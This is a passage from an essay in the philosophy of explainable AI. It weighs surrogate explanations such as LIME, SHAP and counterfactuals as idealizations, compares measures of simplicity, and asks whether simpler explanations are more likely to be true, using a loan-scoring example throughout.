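Fleisher treats these features as evidence for a surrogate only when it also predicts the model's behaviour well, because a mistake can also make a model simpler. He concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which inputs matter most, that people can manipulate some methods, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He concludes that nothing in principle prevents a surrogate from giving understanding. This answers the general argument against surrogates, but an applicant who receives a LIME explanation still needs to know whether that particular explanation is good.

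The comparison with the gas law is weakest where LIME sets an input's weight to zero. A physicist knows that molecules attract one another and why that can be ignored at low pressure, but an applicant who sees no weight beside "debts" can't tell whether debts had no effect, had a small effect, or were left out because the lender had limited the formula to two inputs.

### When does a distortion deceive?

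In *SIDEs* (short for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations"), Sullivan (2024) asks how to distinguish good distortions from bad ones. She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be what makes a distortion bad.

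Sullivan's test has four stages. The person applying it asks what the explanation is for, what kind of idealization it uses and why that kind suits the purpose, whether it passes a rule that makes the standard precise, and whether its users understand its purpose and limits. An explanation must pass all four stages, and the stages must fit together.

For the second stage, Sullivan supposes that explanation methods practise what philosophers call minimalist idealization. It follows Strevens's rule that only difference-makers belong in an explanation: a minimalist may distort a factor that made no difference, but must get the others right. Sullivan offers three rules for checking this. With $f$ for the model and $g$ for the explanation, the map rule requires them to agree on every input:

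$$g(x)=f(x)\quad\text{for all } x$$

The elimination rule concerns the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If $X$ is the full set of inputs and $I_g$ the supposedly irrelevant ones, then removing any of them must leave the model's decision unchanged:

$$f(X\setminus Y)=f(X)\quad\text{for every } Y\subset I_g$$

The third, probabilistic rule requires only that one of the other rules hold with a probability above some threshold $t$.

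LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. Sullivan cites tests in which the best method agreed with the model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that tests the elimination rule directly, but researchers have built models in which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the most important input, which suggests that the methods don't reliably satisfy that rule. The probabilistic version may suit an engineer looking for bugs, but a refused applicant wants the actual reason, and the most probable one may not be enough.

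The map rule seems too strict for this job. Any surrogate that passed it would match the model everywhere, and Rudin says nobody would need the model in that case. The gas law would fail a similar rule, since it gives the wrong pressure in a half-litre container. Sullivan suggests that a full minimalist standard may need both map and elimination, but that standard would allow no errors in the outputs. Elimination is closer to what makes the gas law acceptable, because it concerns one case at a time and tests only whether the omitted factors mattered there. But elimination is difficult in practice because most models need a value for every input. "Removing" someone's debts therefore means putting in some other figure, and the result can depend on which figure is used.

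Counterfactual explanations seem safer because they report the model's own outputs. Sullivan replies that the method still chooses which of many true statements to present, and that a choice that suits one purpose can mislead for another. Suppose an applicant's sex influenced her loan refusal more than any other factor. An explanation meant to help her get a loan next time will leave out her sex, because she can't act on it, and will recommend a higher income. That may be legitimate as advice, but it conceals discrimination if the lender presents it as the reason for the refusal.

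Unlike a description of $f$, advice also has to be true of the world. A method may change only the applicant's income, even though a new job that raised her income would also reset her years in the job. Sullivan cites a finding that most work on such advice does not aim to model these connections. She concludes from existing results, not a new experiment, that both feature scores and counterfactuals run a considerable risk of failing as idealizations.

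One of her remedies is to use several methods together. Chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds because each captures something the other misses, and an engineer could likewise combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. In one study, an attack designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although one designed for SHAP affected LIME. Someone would still have to decide what to believe when the methods conflict, and several explanations at once can confuse an ordinary user.

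### Páez on toy surrogates

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Andrés Páez doubts that very simple global surrogates, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, are idealizations in either of the usual senses. Scientists adopt some idealizations because the full calculation is too hard, and hope to remove them later. Nobody hopes to remove the simplifications from a surrogate, because the result would be the model it was meant to explain. Idealizations of the other kind, called minimalist, have to identify the factors that made the difference, but training can produce many equally accurate surrogates that use different inputs. Páez infers that a surrogate's value can't come from its resemblance to the model. He thinks it comes from what people can do with the surrogate, such as use the model successfully and draw correct what-if inferences about it.

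His main example is a decision tree that other researchers extracted from a random forest classifying patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. In a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a rule list. Páez requires any toy surrogate to approximate the model's performance to a reasonable degree, and he requires user studies showing that people can interpret it. Researchers often neglect the user studies. According to a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included one.

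Páez presents this as an account on which understanding does not require truth, but the account still requires accuracy in two ways. The surrogate has to approximate the model, and the inferences people draw from the surrogate have to be correct. His argument from many equally good surrogates is also less damaging than he suggests. If one tree relies on cholesterol and another on age, someone with access to the forest can change each input and see how the forest's classification changes.

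### Is the falsehood part of what people understand?

Some philosophers, known as factivists, accept that idealizations are useful but maintain that understanding consists of truths. Potochnik describes several versions of this view. Insa Lawler holds that a falsehood can enable understanding without being part of it. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding requires an approximately true explanation, and treats idealizations as aids to human thinking. Strevens thinks the gas law's false assumption conveys the truth that forces between molecules make no difference to the behaviour in question.

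Potochnik objects that scientists keep the gas law even where they have a more accurate equation, and that biologists maintain several differently idealized accounts of the same behaviour. If truth were their only aim, they ought to remove the falsehoods whenever they could. A factivist can answer that scientists keep the simpler law for convenience, which is a practical benefit and not a form of understanding. The disagreement is limited, since Potochnik agrees that explanations must meet some accuracy requirement and that an idealized model as a whole should be approximately true.

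A LIME explanation might tell an applicant, "Your score is a weighted sum of your income and your missed payments." This is false, but the explanation also conveys a claim that may be true: "For applicants much like you, income and missed payments affect the score more than debts do." A factivist would say the applicant understands only the second claim, while Potochnik would say the first helps her see it. On either view, the explanation fails if the second claim is also false.

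### Testing one surrogate

Whether a surrogate's errors matter therefore depends on whether they are known, whether they are confined to certain cases, and whether they are harmless for the question someone is asking. Suppose the refused applicant earns £30,000 and has missed two payments. LIME, limited to two inputs, gives the lender this formula for her score, where $I$ is income in thousands of pounds and $m$ is the number of missed payments:

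$$g = 0.40 + 0.01\,(I-30) - 0.05\,(m-2)$$

To find the errors, the lender changes her application in several ways and runs both $f$ and $g$ each time.

| Change to the application | Model $f$ | Surrogate $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Income of £33,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| One missed payment instead of two | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Debts cut by a tenth | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| A different postcode | 0.43 | 0.40 |
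| Income of £45,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Debts doubled | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The applicant may ask whether a slightly higher income, one fewer missed payment or slightly lower debts would help her most. The surrogate ranks one fewer missed payment first, £3,000 of extra income second and lower debts last, as the model does. The surrogate is badly wrong about doubled debts, but she did not ask about those, so it is a good idealization for her question.

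If she asks what salary would have got her the loan, the surrogate gives the wrong answer. The threshold is 0.60, which $g$ reaches at £50,000 and $f$ at £45,000. Someone who relied on $g$ might put off applying until she earned £5,000 more than she needed. The lender should answer this question by running $f$, which gives a short and exactly true answer.

An auditor who asks whether $f$ uses postcodes would get the wrong answer from $g$, which has no term for them. The error is only 0.03, and $g$ would pass the elimination rule for this change because $f$ refuses the applicant at both postcodes. But the auditor wants to know whether postcodes have any effect, so this error matters more to the auditor than the error of 0.18 over doubled debts did to the applicant. The lender found it only by trying another postcode on $f$, and nobody outside Northpointe could make that check on COMPAS.

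### What a faithful description can deliver

The applicant might also ask whether a higher income would make her more likely to repay. Even an error-free surrogate would not answer this, because her question is about borrowers, not $f$. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that the gap between the two remains even when the model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes it perfectly.

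Heatmaps showed that existing networks for detecting Covid-19 from chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right on the film. The heatmaps were faithful, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers had predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

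New data exposed that fault, but Oh and Jin describe one that new data might never expose. Suppose that sick patients lie on the X-ray table differently from healthy ones in every hospital researchers can test. A network that relies on posture and one that relies on signs of disease would make the same predictions in all of them. To tell the networks apart, researchers would need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They would have to alter an existing image or find a ward where all patients are positioned alike, and either would require them to already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

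In Oh and Jin's last case, two models both match the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one works internally as the phenomenon does. Both models score perfectly on a test of their predictions, and both explanations score perfectly on a test of whether they match their own models. Neither test uses information about how the phenomenon works internally, so the two together can't identify the right model. Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest a hypothesis about the world if independent evidence or theory supports it, but can't establish the hypothesis alone.

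Páez says that patients can use the diabetes tree to see how lower cholesterol and less smoking would change their classification, but he acknowledges that the tree supplies no causal information. A doctor could use the tree to tell a patient, accurately, that the forest would predict a lower risk for them if their cholesterol were normal. Only medical evidence could show whether lowering their cholesterol would protect them from diabetes.

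## What makes one explanation simpler than another?

Anyone who gives up accuracy for a simpler explanation needs a way to tell which of two explanations is simpler. The counts in LIME's penalty $\Omega$ cannot be used to compare a linear formula with a decision tree. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several other measures, which often rank explanations differently.

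### Counting parts

An explanation is more parsimonious if it mentions fewer entities. In an explanation of the lender's model $f$, the entities might be inputs, rules or groups of units inside a network. "Income and missed payments" is easy to compare with "income, missed payments and debts" because the longer list contains everything in the shorter one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* says that this kind of containment is enough to make one theory more parsimonious than another, but that rival theories more often overlap, each including something the other lacks.

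In those cases, someone has to decide what to count. The rule list by Angelino and colleagues for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend has three rules, five conditions and three inputs (sex, age and prior offences). A list of two rules with four conditions each would be simpler by number of rules but more complex by number of conditions. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adds that counting gives a very complicated entity the same weight as a very simple one.

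Adding an entity can also make the rest of an explanation simpler. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbits of the known planets by proposing an unobserved planet, Neptune. This added an object but left the laws of motion unchanged. Philosophers call the simplicity of a theory's principles elegance, and here it favoured adding Neptune, even though parsimony favoured a theory with fewer entities. An engineer who finds a group of units in a network that responds to heavy debts faces the same choice. Naming the group adds an entity, but it may let the engineer describe the rest of the network in a sentence.

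### Free parameters and capacity

Karl Popper suggested in 1934 that the simplicity of a theory depends on how many numbers a scientist can choose freely when fitting it to data. A straight line, $y=a+bx$, has two such parameters and a parabola has three. He based this on the idea that simple theories are easier to refute. A straight line can be drawn through any two points, but a third point can show that the data do not follow a line.

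Statisticians have largely replaced the parameter count with measures of capacity, which is the variety of patterns that a class of functions can fit. The best known is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of functions "shatters" a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points "accept" or "refuse", some function in the class reproduces the labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines on a flat surface have a VC dimension of three, because they can shatter three points that do not lie in a row but cannot shatter any four. For instance, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

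Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, show that capacity can differ greatly from the number of parameters. In one of their examples, a model accepts an applicant with the single input $x$ if $\sin(bx)$ is positive, so $b$ is the only parameter. Suppose three applicants have the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the model must refuse the first, accept the second and refuse the third. Setting $b=1011\pi$ does this. Other values of $b$ produce the remaining seven labellings, and the method extends to a fourth applicant at 0.0001, a fifth at 0.00001 and so on without limit. The paper's claim that the class shatters any finite set of points is slightly too strong, because no $b$ gives accept, accept, refuse, accept at the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. The VC dimension is still infinite, since the definition requires only one shattered set of each size.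 Conversely, support vector machines, a widely used kind of classifier, can have a great many parameters and a low VC dimension.

The choice of inputs also adds capacity that a parameter count does not measure. A rule of the form "accept if this one fact is true" has no numerical parameters. But if the lender holds 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 100 such rules, which could be enough to produce all 64 labellings of six applicants.

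Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the data at hand. The statistician replaces the label of each of $n$ records with the result of a coin toss, $\sigma_i=+1$ or $-1$, finds the function in the class $G$ that agrees best with these random labels, and averages the agreement over all possible tosses:

$$R_n(G)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{g\in G}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\right]$$

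If every $g$ outputs $+1$ or $-1$, a class that can reproduce any labelling scores 1, and a class with a single function scores 0. A class that contains only "accept everyone" and "refuse everyone" scores 0.5 on two applicants. The two coins match half the time, and one of the functions then has an agreement of 1. The rest of the time, each function gets one label right and one wrong, so the agreement is 0.

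Parameter counts and capacity describe the class of candidates from which someone chose an explanation. Once chosen, the explanation has no free parameters, and a class containing only that explanation has a VC dimension of zero. These measures help a statistician judge whether a surrogate has fitted chance patterns in the sample of outputs used to train it. They do not show whether a loan applicant can read the surrogate, since a two-input formula is equally readable whether the lender picked it from ten candidates or ten million.

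### Counting bits

Description length applies to the explanation itself. It is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to write the explanation down in an agreed code. Suppose $f$ has 100 inputs and a linear surrogate uses three of them. There are 161,700 ways to choose three inputs from 100, so naming the three takes $\log_2 161{,}700$, or about 17.3 bits. If each weight can take 256 values, it costs 8 bits, and the total is

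$$\log_2\binom{100}{3}+3\times 8\approx 17.3+24\approx 41\text{ bits}$$

A formula with a weight for every input can list the weights in a fixed order, so it doesn't have to name the inputs, but it takes $100\times 8=800$ bits. The code works only if the reader already knows how many inputs the surrogate uses. If that number could be anything from 0 to 100, stating it would take up to 7 more bits.

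This measure and parsimony can rank even very similar explanations differently. A surrogate with two inputs and more precise 16-bit weights takes 12.3 bits for the names and 32 for the weights, or about 44 in all, so it has fewer parts than the three-input surrogate but a longer description. Description length also handles the sine classifier better than the parameter count does. In the construction above, $b$ is $\pi$ multiplied by a whole number that gains a digit with every additional applicant, so a single parameter eventually holds as much information as a long list.

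Bit counts depend on the code. If the 100 weights happened to be the numbers from 1 to 100 in order, the code above would still need 800 bits, although a one-line program could print them. Kolmogorov complexity allows for every pattern of this kind. For a programming language or universal computer $U$, it is the length of the shortest program $p$ that outputs the object $x$:

$$K_U(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\}$$

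No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so people have to approximate it, for example with the size of a compressed file. An object with low Kolmogorov complexity can also be hard to understand. Suppose Bob's network were untrained, and its hundred million parameters came straight from a random-number generator with a known starting value. A few lines of code could reproduce the whole network, but they wouldn't help Alice predict its answers.

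### Simplicity depends on vocabulary

Suppose the lender records whether each applicant's home is in the UK ($A$) and whether her bank is in the UK ($B$), and its model refuses applicants for whom exactly one of these is true. The condition "($A$ and not $B$) or ($B$ and not $A$)" has four literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. If the lender's form also has a box $C$ for "exactly one of home and bank is in the UK", the same condition can be written with one literal, $C$.

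Someone who starts with $B$ and $C$ can say "home and bank don't match" in one literal, but must write "her home is in the UK" as "($B$ and not $C$) or ($C$ and not $B$)", which takes four. Each vocabulary makes one condition short and the other long, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary.

Which explanation seems simpler can depend on the language used to state it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1955 with the invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but only to people whose language has a word for green. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) extends this to programs. A program that prints zeros forever is shorter in Python than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever, but it is longer in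 a "gruesome" language with different basic operations.

Definitions reduce the problem. A person who has only $A$ and $B$ can define $C$ once, using four literals, and then write it as a single literal each time. Ten rules that each mention the mismatch need 40 literals without the definition and 14 with it. Moving to a worse vocabulary therefore adds a fixed number of literals, however many times the new word is used.

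### What the invariance theorem repairs

The same reasoning gives the main result about Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. For any two universal languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every object }x$$

To see why, take the shortest Python program for $x$ and put a Python interpreter written in LISP in front of it. The result is a LISP program for $x$, longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every $x$. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) use these two languages as an example and note that the constant may be large but stops mattering once the strings are long enough. If $c$ is 1,000 bits, changing the language can alter the complexity of a million-bit file by at most 0.1% of the file's length.

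Explanations for people are much shorter than that. Suppose the two surrogates had Kolmogorov complexities of 41 and 800 bits in some language. A different language could add up to $c$ to the lower figure and subtract up to $c$ from the higher one, so the theorem guarantees the same ranking only if $2c$ is less than 759. That would require an interpreter of under 380 bits, or about 47 characters of program text, and a real Python interpreter is far longer. Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). Even on that estimate, the theorem might not establish that three weights are simpler than a hundred, and it can't rank the two-input and three-input surrogates, which differ by only three bits.

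The theorem also permits languages designed around a particular string. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to add one exception to an ordinary language so that a very short program outputs a long string of the designer's choice. The new language is still universal and the theorem still holds, but the chosen string now counts as simple. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that the complexities per symbol converge if someone fixes two languages first and then looks at longer and longer sequences. But if someone picks the sequence before the languages, the difference between the two complexities "can be literally anything".

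One response is to look for a language that seems natural and measure every explanation in it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that choosing a universal computer amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, and that an encoding is easier to defend as natural than a machine is. It also lists this choice among the field's open problems. For an explanation meant for a person, the natural encoding would presumably be close to the terms that person already knows, which vary from person to person.

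### Simplicity for a particular reader

Watson and Floridi accept this dependence on the reader. They doubt that simplicity makes sense apart from any mind, and argue that it would be of little use to Alice if it did. Suppose explanation $g_1$ is simpler than $g_2$ by someone's preferred definition, but tests show that Alice understands the implications of $g_2$ better. Telling her that $g_1$ is really simpler would not help her. Watson and Floridi therefore equate simplicity with intelligibility to Alice, which they measure by her errors in predicting what the explanation implies.

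What Alice finds intelligible depends heavily on the level of abstraction, meaning the variables Bob uses to describe the model. Watson and Floridi's example is a network that reads handwritten digits and mistakes a 1 for a 7. Each image has 784 pixels, and an explanation at that level would list brightness values and their effects. Alice would probably prefer an explanation in terms of curves and edges, such as that the network mistook a stray mark for the horizontal bar of a 7. In Watson and Floridi's framework, Alice states the level she wants and Bob translates the inputs into it, for example by grouping pixels into patches or genes into biological pathways. Watson and Floridi object that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity capture only how the units of an explanation relate to one another, not which units are chosen.

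"Horizontal bar" is a short explanation only because Alice already knows what one looks like, so Bob does not have to define it. A full definition in pixels would have to cover bars of every thickness, slant and position, and might be longer than the pixel-level explanation it replaced. This brings the relational view closer to description length than Watson and Floridi imply in their criticism of objective measures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's description length relative to a background theory. If that background is whatever Alice knows, the explanation about the bar is short for her but long for someone who has never seen writing. The two views still differ over effort, since a short message can take a long time to unpack, as the program for the random network does.

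Watson and Floridi argue that once the level of abstraction and everything about Alice are fixed, explanations have a single correct order of simplicity, and only explanations at different levels may be impossible to compare. This fairly answers the possible objection that if simplicity varies from person to person, any explanation can count as simple. Whether a shelf is within reach also varies from person to person, but any given person either can or can't reach it. The order of simplicity will also depend on what Alice has to do with the explanation, so whoever tests her must specify a task.

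Researchers usually test whether people can simulate the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for an input, from counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after the input is changed. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues set similar tasks and also asked people to check whether a recommendation agreed with a set of rules. The rules were about the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge.

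Naming a recurring combination of conditions shortens a set of rules, but it also gives the reader a new idea to remember. In their experiment, Lage and colleagues found that newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did. The reduction from 40 literals to 14 may therefore help a reader less than it appears to.

Bit counts also don't show when a formula becomes too large for a reader to simulate. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) mentions an earlier study in which participants could simulate a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight. In the code for the lender's surrogates, with 8-bit weights, formulas of those sizes would take about 28 and 101 bits. The bit count rises steadily between those sizes, and only an experiment could show where people stop being able to simulate the model.

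### Choosing a measure

Objective measures have practical advantages over a test of one reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want standard mathematical definitions because researchers in mechanistic interpretability have used the same terms in different senses, which makes their methods hard to compare. Two laboratories that test the same explanation on different volunteers may get different results, but they will calculate the same length in bits if they use the same code. Software such as LIME also needs a measure it can calculate, since it cannot test every candidate formula on a panel of applicants.

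A bit count is also harder to abuse than a judgment of clarity, because anyone can check it. A lender who judged simplicity by what its customers found clear could pick whichever explanation reassured them. But the lender could also cheat on the bit count by combining all 100 inputs into an "affordability index" and telling the applicant, "Your index was below 60." That explanation has one entity, takes very few bits and is easy for her to understand, but it does not tell her what a higher income would do. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the vocabulary in advance, or by counting the bits needed to define new terms, which would add back the 800 bits for the weights inside the index. A simulation test would also expose the problem if it asked about income and debts rather than the index.

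The choice of measure then depends on the job:

| Job | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Search automatically among explanations of one form | Number of inputs, rules or conditions |
| Judge whether a surrogate has fitted accidents in its training sample | VC dimension or Rademacher complexity |
| Compare explanations of different forms, or ones that introduce new terms | Description length in a published code, with definitions included |
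| Prove general results about very long objects | Kolmogorov complexity |
| Give an explanation to a particular person | That person's success in using it |

Description length is useful for comparing methods of breaking down a network's activity, and some researchers have used it to score one such method, sparse autoencoders.

Whether fewer parts make an explanation better depends on how people will use it. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports a study that tested eighteen combinations of task, model and reader on simulated users, and then a selection of them on people. Sparse explanations, which give most inputs a weight of zero, were best when people had to predict the model's output under time pressure. Without time pressure, explanations chosen for faithfulness to the model did equally well. Faithful explanations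 were best for detecting whether a model used a forbidden input, and robust ones, which stay much the same for similar inputs, were best for predicting the effect of a change. A refused applicant with a minute to read a letter is therefore likely to need a formula with few inputs, but an auditor with a week to find out whether $f$ uses postcodes should accept a longer formula if it is more faithful.

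## Is a simpler explanation more likely to be true?

Suppose two explanations of the lender's model $f$ fit everything anyone has observed about it, and one is simpler by an agreed measure. The simpler one may be easier to use, but whether it is more likely to be true is a separate question. People defend Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler hypothesis, on both grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include simplicity among the "explanatory virtues", which they define as reliable indicators of truth. If they are right, an engineer with two such explanations has a reason to believe the simpler one.

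### The Bayesian argument

One argument for Occam's razor doesn't assume that the world is simple. A hypothesis has to divide its probability among the results it can fit. One with fewer adjustable parts can fit fewer results, so it gives each of them more probability and gains more support when one occurs.

Suppose an auditor tests $f$ on four invented applicants, one for each combination of high or low income with some or no missed payments. Hypothesis A is that the model goes by income alone. It has one adjustable bit, which is whether the model accepts the high earners or the low earners, so it allows two patterns of decisions and gives each a probability of 1/2. Hypothesis B is that someone set the decision for each combination separately. It has four adjustable bits, allows sixteen patterns and gives each 1/16. The model accepts both high earners and refuses both low earners, which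 is a pattern that both hypotheses allow:

$$\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid A)}{P(\text{pattern}\mid B)}=\frac{1/2}{1/16}=8$$

If the auditor began by thinking A and B equally likely, and ruled out everything else, A now has a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. If the model had refused one of the high earners, that would have ruled out A.

The arithmetic is correct, but the factor of 8 assumes that all sixteen patterns are equally likely under B. An auditor who knows that lenders rarely prefer low earners would not make that assumption. If the observed pattern had a probability of 1/4 under B, A's advantage would fall to 2 to 1. The starting odds matter too. Even with the factor of 8, an auditor who first thought B eight times as likely as A would end up undecided.

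The comparison also requires B to be a rival to A, which it is because it describes a different way the pattern could have come about. If B meant only that some table of decisions describes the model, B would be true whenever A was, so it could not be less probable than A.

By the same argument, a hypothesis gains from making precise predictions, even if it is long. A long and bizarre hypothesis could have nothing left to adjust and predict exactly this pattern. It would then give the pattern a probability of 1, and its odds relative to A would double after the test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list precision separately from simplicity for this kind of reason. A Bayesian who wants to resist the bizarre hypothesis has to give it a low prior (its probability before the test).

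### Putting simplicity into the prior

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction favors simpler explanations by giving a description of $L$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-L}$. Under this prior, the three-input surrogate of 41 bits would start with odds of $2^{759}$ to 1 over the surrogate of 800 bits. Because the prior assumes that simplicity indicates truth, someone who doubts that has been given no reason to adopt it.

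Solomonoff's defenders can point to a theorem. If a computable process generates a sequence of bits, the predictions of such a mixture of hypotheses converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities. Sterkenburg answers that the proof doesn't depend on simplicity, only on the mixture giving every computable hypothesis some weight above zero. A mixture that gave the 800-bit surrogate more weight than the 41-bit one would converge too.

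A weak preference for simplicity follows from the rules of probability. The probabilities of infinitely many hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so only finitely many can be above, for example, one in a million. Every hypothesis beyond some length must therefore have a lower probability than that. But the rules don't determine that length, and shorter hypotheses can have probabilities in any order. The explanations people read are short enough that this preference doesn't apply to them.

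### Forster and Sober on overfitting

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended simplicity as an aid to prediction. They relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike about overfitting, which happens when a formula fits chance variation in its data along with the underlying pattern.

Suppose someone measures a fixed quantity ten times, with random errors whose variance is 1, and estimates the quantity by averaging the measurements. The squared distances of the measurements from the true value add up to 10 on average. Their squared distances from their own average add up to only 9, because the errors in the sample pull that average towards the measurements. For ten new measurements, the squared distances from the old average add up to 11. The estimate therefore fits the old data better than the true value does, but fits new data worse.

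Statisticians usually score fit by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a formula gives to the data. On that scale, the difference between 9 and 11 is worth exactly 1. Akaike showed that, for large samples, each adjustable parameter flatters the fit by about this amount. To estimate how well a family of formulas with $k$ parameters will predict, one therefore subtracts $k$ from the log-likelihood of its best-fitting member and divides by the number of data points $n$:

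$$\frac{1}{n}\big(\log P(\text{data}\mid\text{best member})-k\big)$$

Suppose a straight line with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −20, and a curve with six has −18. Subtracting the number of parameters from each log-likelihood gives −22 for the line and −24 for the curve, so the line should predict better even though the curve fits the data better.

The theorem assumes that new data come from the same source as the old and that the parameter estimates vary in a regular way from sample to sample. Its score is right on average but can be wrong in a given case. Most importantly, the score estimates predictive accuracy, not truth. If the real relationship is slightly curved and there are only twenty records, a straight line may predict better than a curve even though the line is false.

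Forster and Sober also raised a problem with their own view. After seeing the data, someone could pick a wiggly curve that passes through every point and treat it as a family of its own, with no adjustable parameters and so no penalty. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) answers the same problem for a related method by noting that the method's guarantees cover only families chosen before seeing the data. He also reports a consensus that the method's lessons for science are limited. For instance, it doesn't reconstruct the reasons for preferring Copernicus's astronomy to Ptolemy's.

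The argument for simplicity applies when the lender trains $f$, because borrowers' behaviour is partly random. It applies less to explaining $f$, because the scores $f$ produces contain no random errors for a surrogate to fit, although a small sample of applications can still be unrepresentative.

### The bound from Occam learning

"Occam's Razor", a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues, gives a result that does not require noisy data. The main step is a counting argument. Suppose the lender fixes a list $H$ of candidate surrogates in advance, each of which predicts "accept" or "refuse", and then checks them against $f$ on $m$ randomly chosen applications.

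A surrogate that disagrees with $f$ on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all applications has a chance of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ of passing every check, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any such surrogate on the list passes is then at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, where $|H|$ is the length of the list. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ gives a bound on the error of whichever surrogate the lender finds that passes. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

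$$\text{error}\le\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

There are about 2.7 trillion linear surrogates with three of 100 inputs and 8-bit weights. If one of them matches $f$ on 1,000 random applications, the lender can conclude, with $\delta=0.05$, that the surrogate disagrees with $f$ on at most about 3.2% of applications. For surrogates that weight all 100 inputs, the same calculation gives a bound of 56%, which is higher than the 50% disagreement expected from tossing a coin. The lender would need a match on about 17,600 applications to lower the bound to 3.2%.

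The bound depends only on the length of the list, so it doesn't prove that shorter formulas deserve more trust. Sterkenburg (2023), in an earlier paper also called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, recounts that Judea Pearl had noticed in 1978 that any other list with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. Daniel Herrmann later made the point against Blumer and colleagues by constructing an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from small sets of complex hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee. If the lender wrote down 2.7 trillion of the 100-input formulas at random before testing, and one of them matched $f$ on all 1,000 applications, it would deserve as much trust as the three-input formula.

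Simplicity matters here because there are few short formulas. Having few candidates is useful only if one of them fits $f$. Whether a three-input formula fits depends on $f$, and the bound can't be used to determine this.

### Kelly on changing one's mind

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects arguments of this kind because they concern prediction, while he wants to know why simplicity should help anyone find the true theory. He argues that preferring simpler theories minimizes the number of times an inquirer may have to retract a conclusion before reaching the truth.

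Suppose an auditor tests which inputs $f$ uses by changing one input at a time on more and more applications, and so far only income has changed a decision. A cautious auditor concludes that $f$ uses income alone. If changing the postcode later alters a decision, she adds postcode and has retracted once. A bolder auditor concludes now that $f$ uses postcode too. If postcode continues to have no effect, he must eventually drop it from his conclusion, because otherwise he would never reach the truth about a model that ignores it. Changing the postcode may then alter the decision on a rare application, and he has to retract a second time.

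Kelly proved that any method that is sure to reach the truth, but at some point goes beyond the simplest answer compatible with the evidence, risks more retractions in the worst case than a method that never does. The proof applies to questions where the complexity of an answer corresponds to a number of effects, each of which will eventually show up if it is real but may take arbitrarily long to do so.

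The theorem does not assume that simple answers are probable, so it avoids the charge of circularity. For the same reason, it can't show that the cautious auditor's current answer is probably true. If $f$ does use postcode and the next test reveals it, the bolder auditor was right first and never retracts anything. The philosopher John Norton classes Kelly's kind of argument as a pragmatic one about efficient searching. That seems fair, although a search that is sure to end at the truth is more than just convenient.

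### No free lunch

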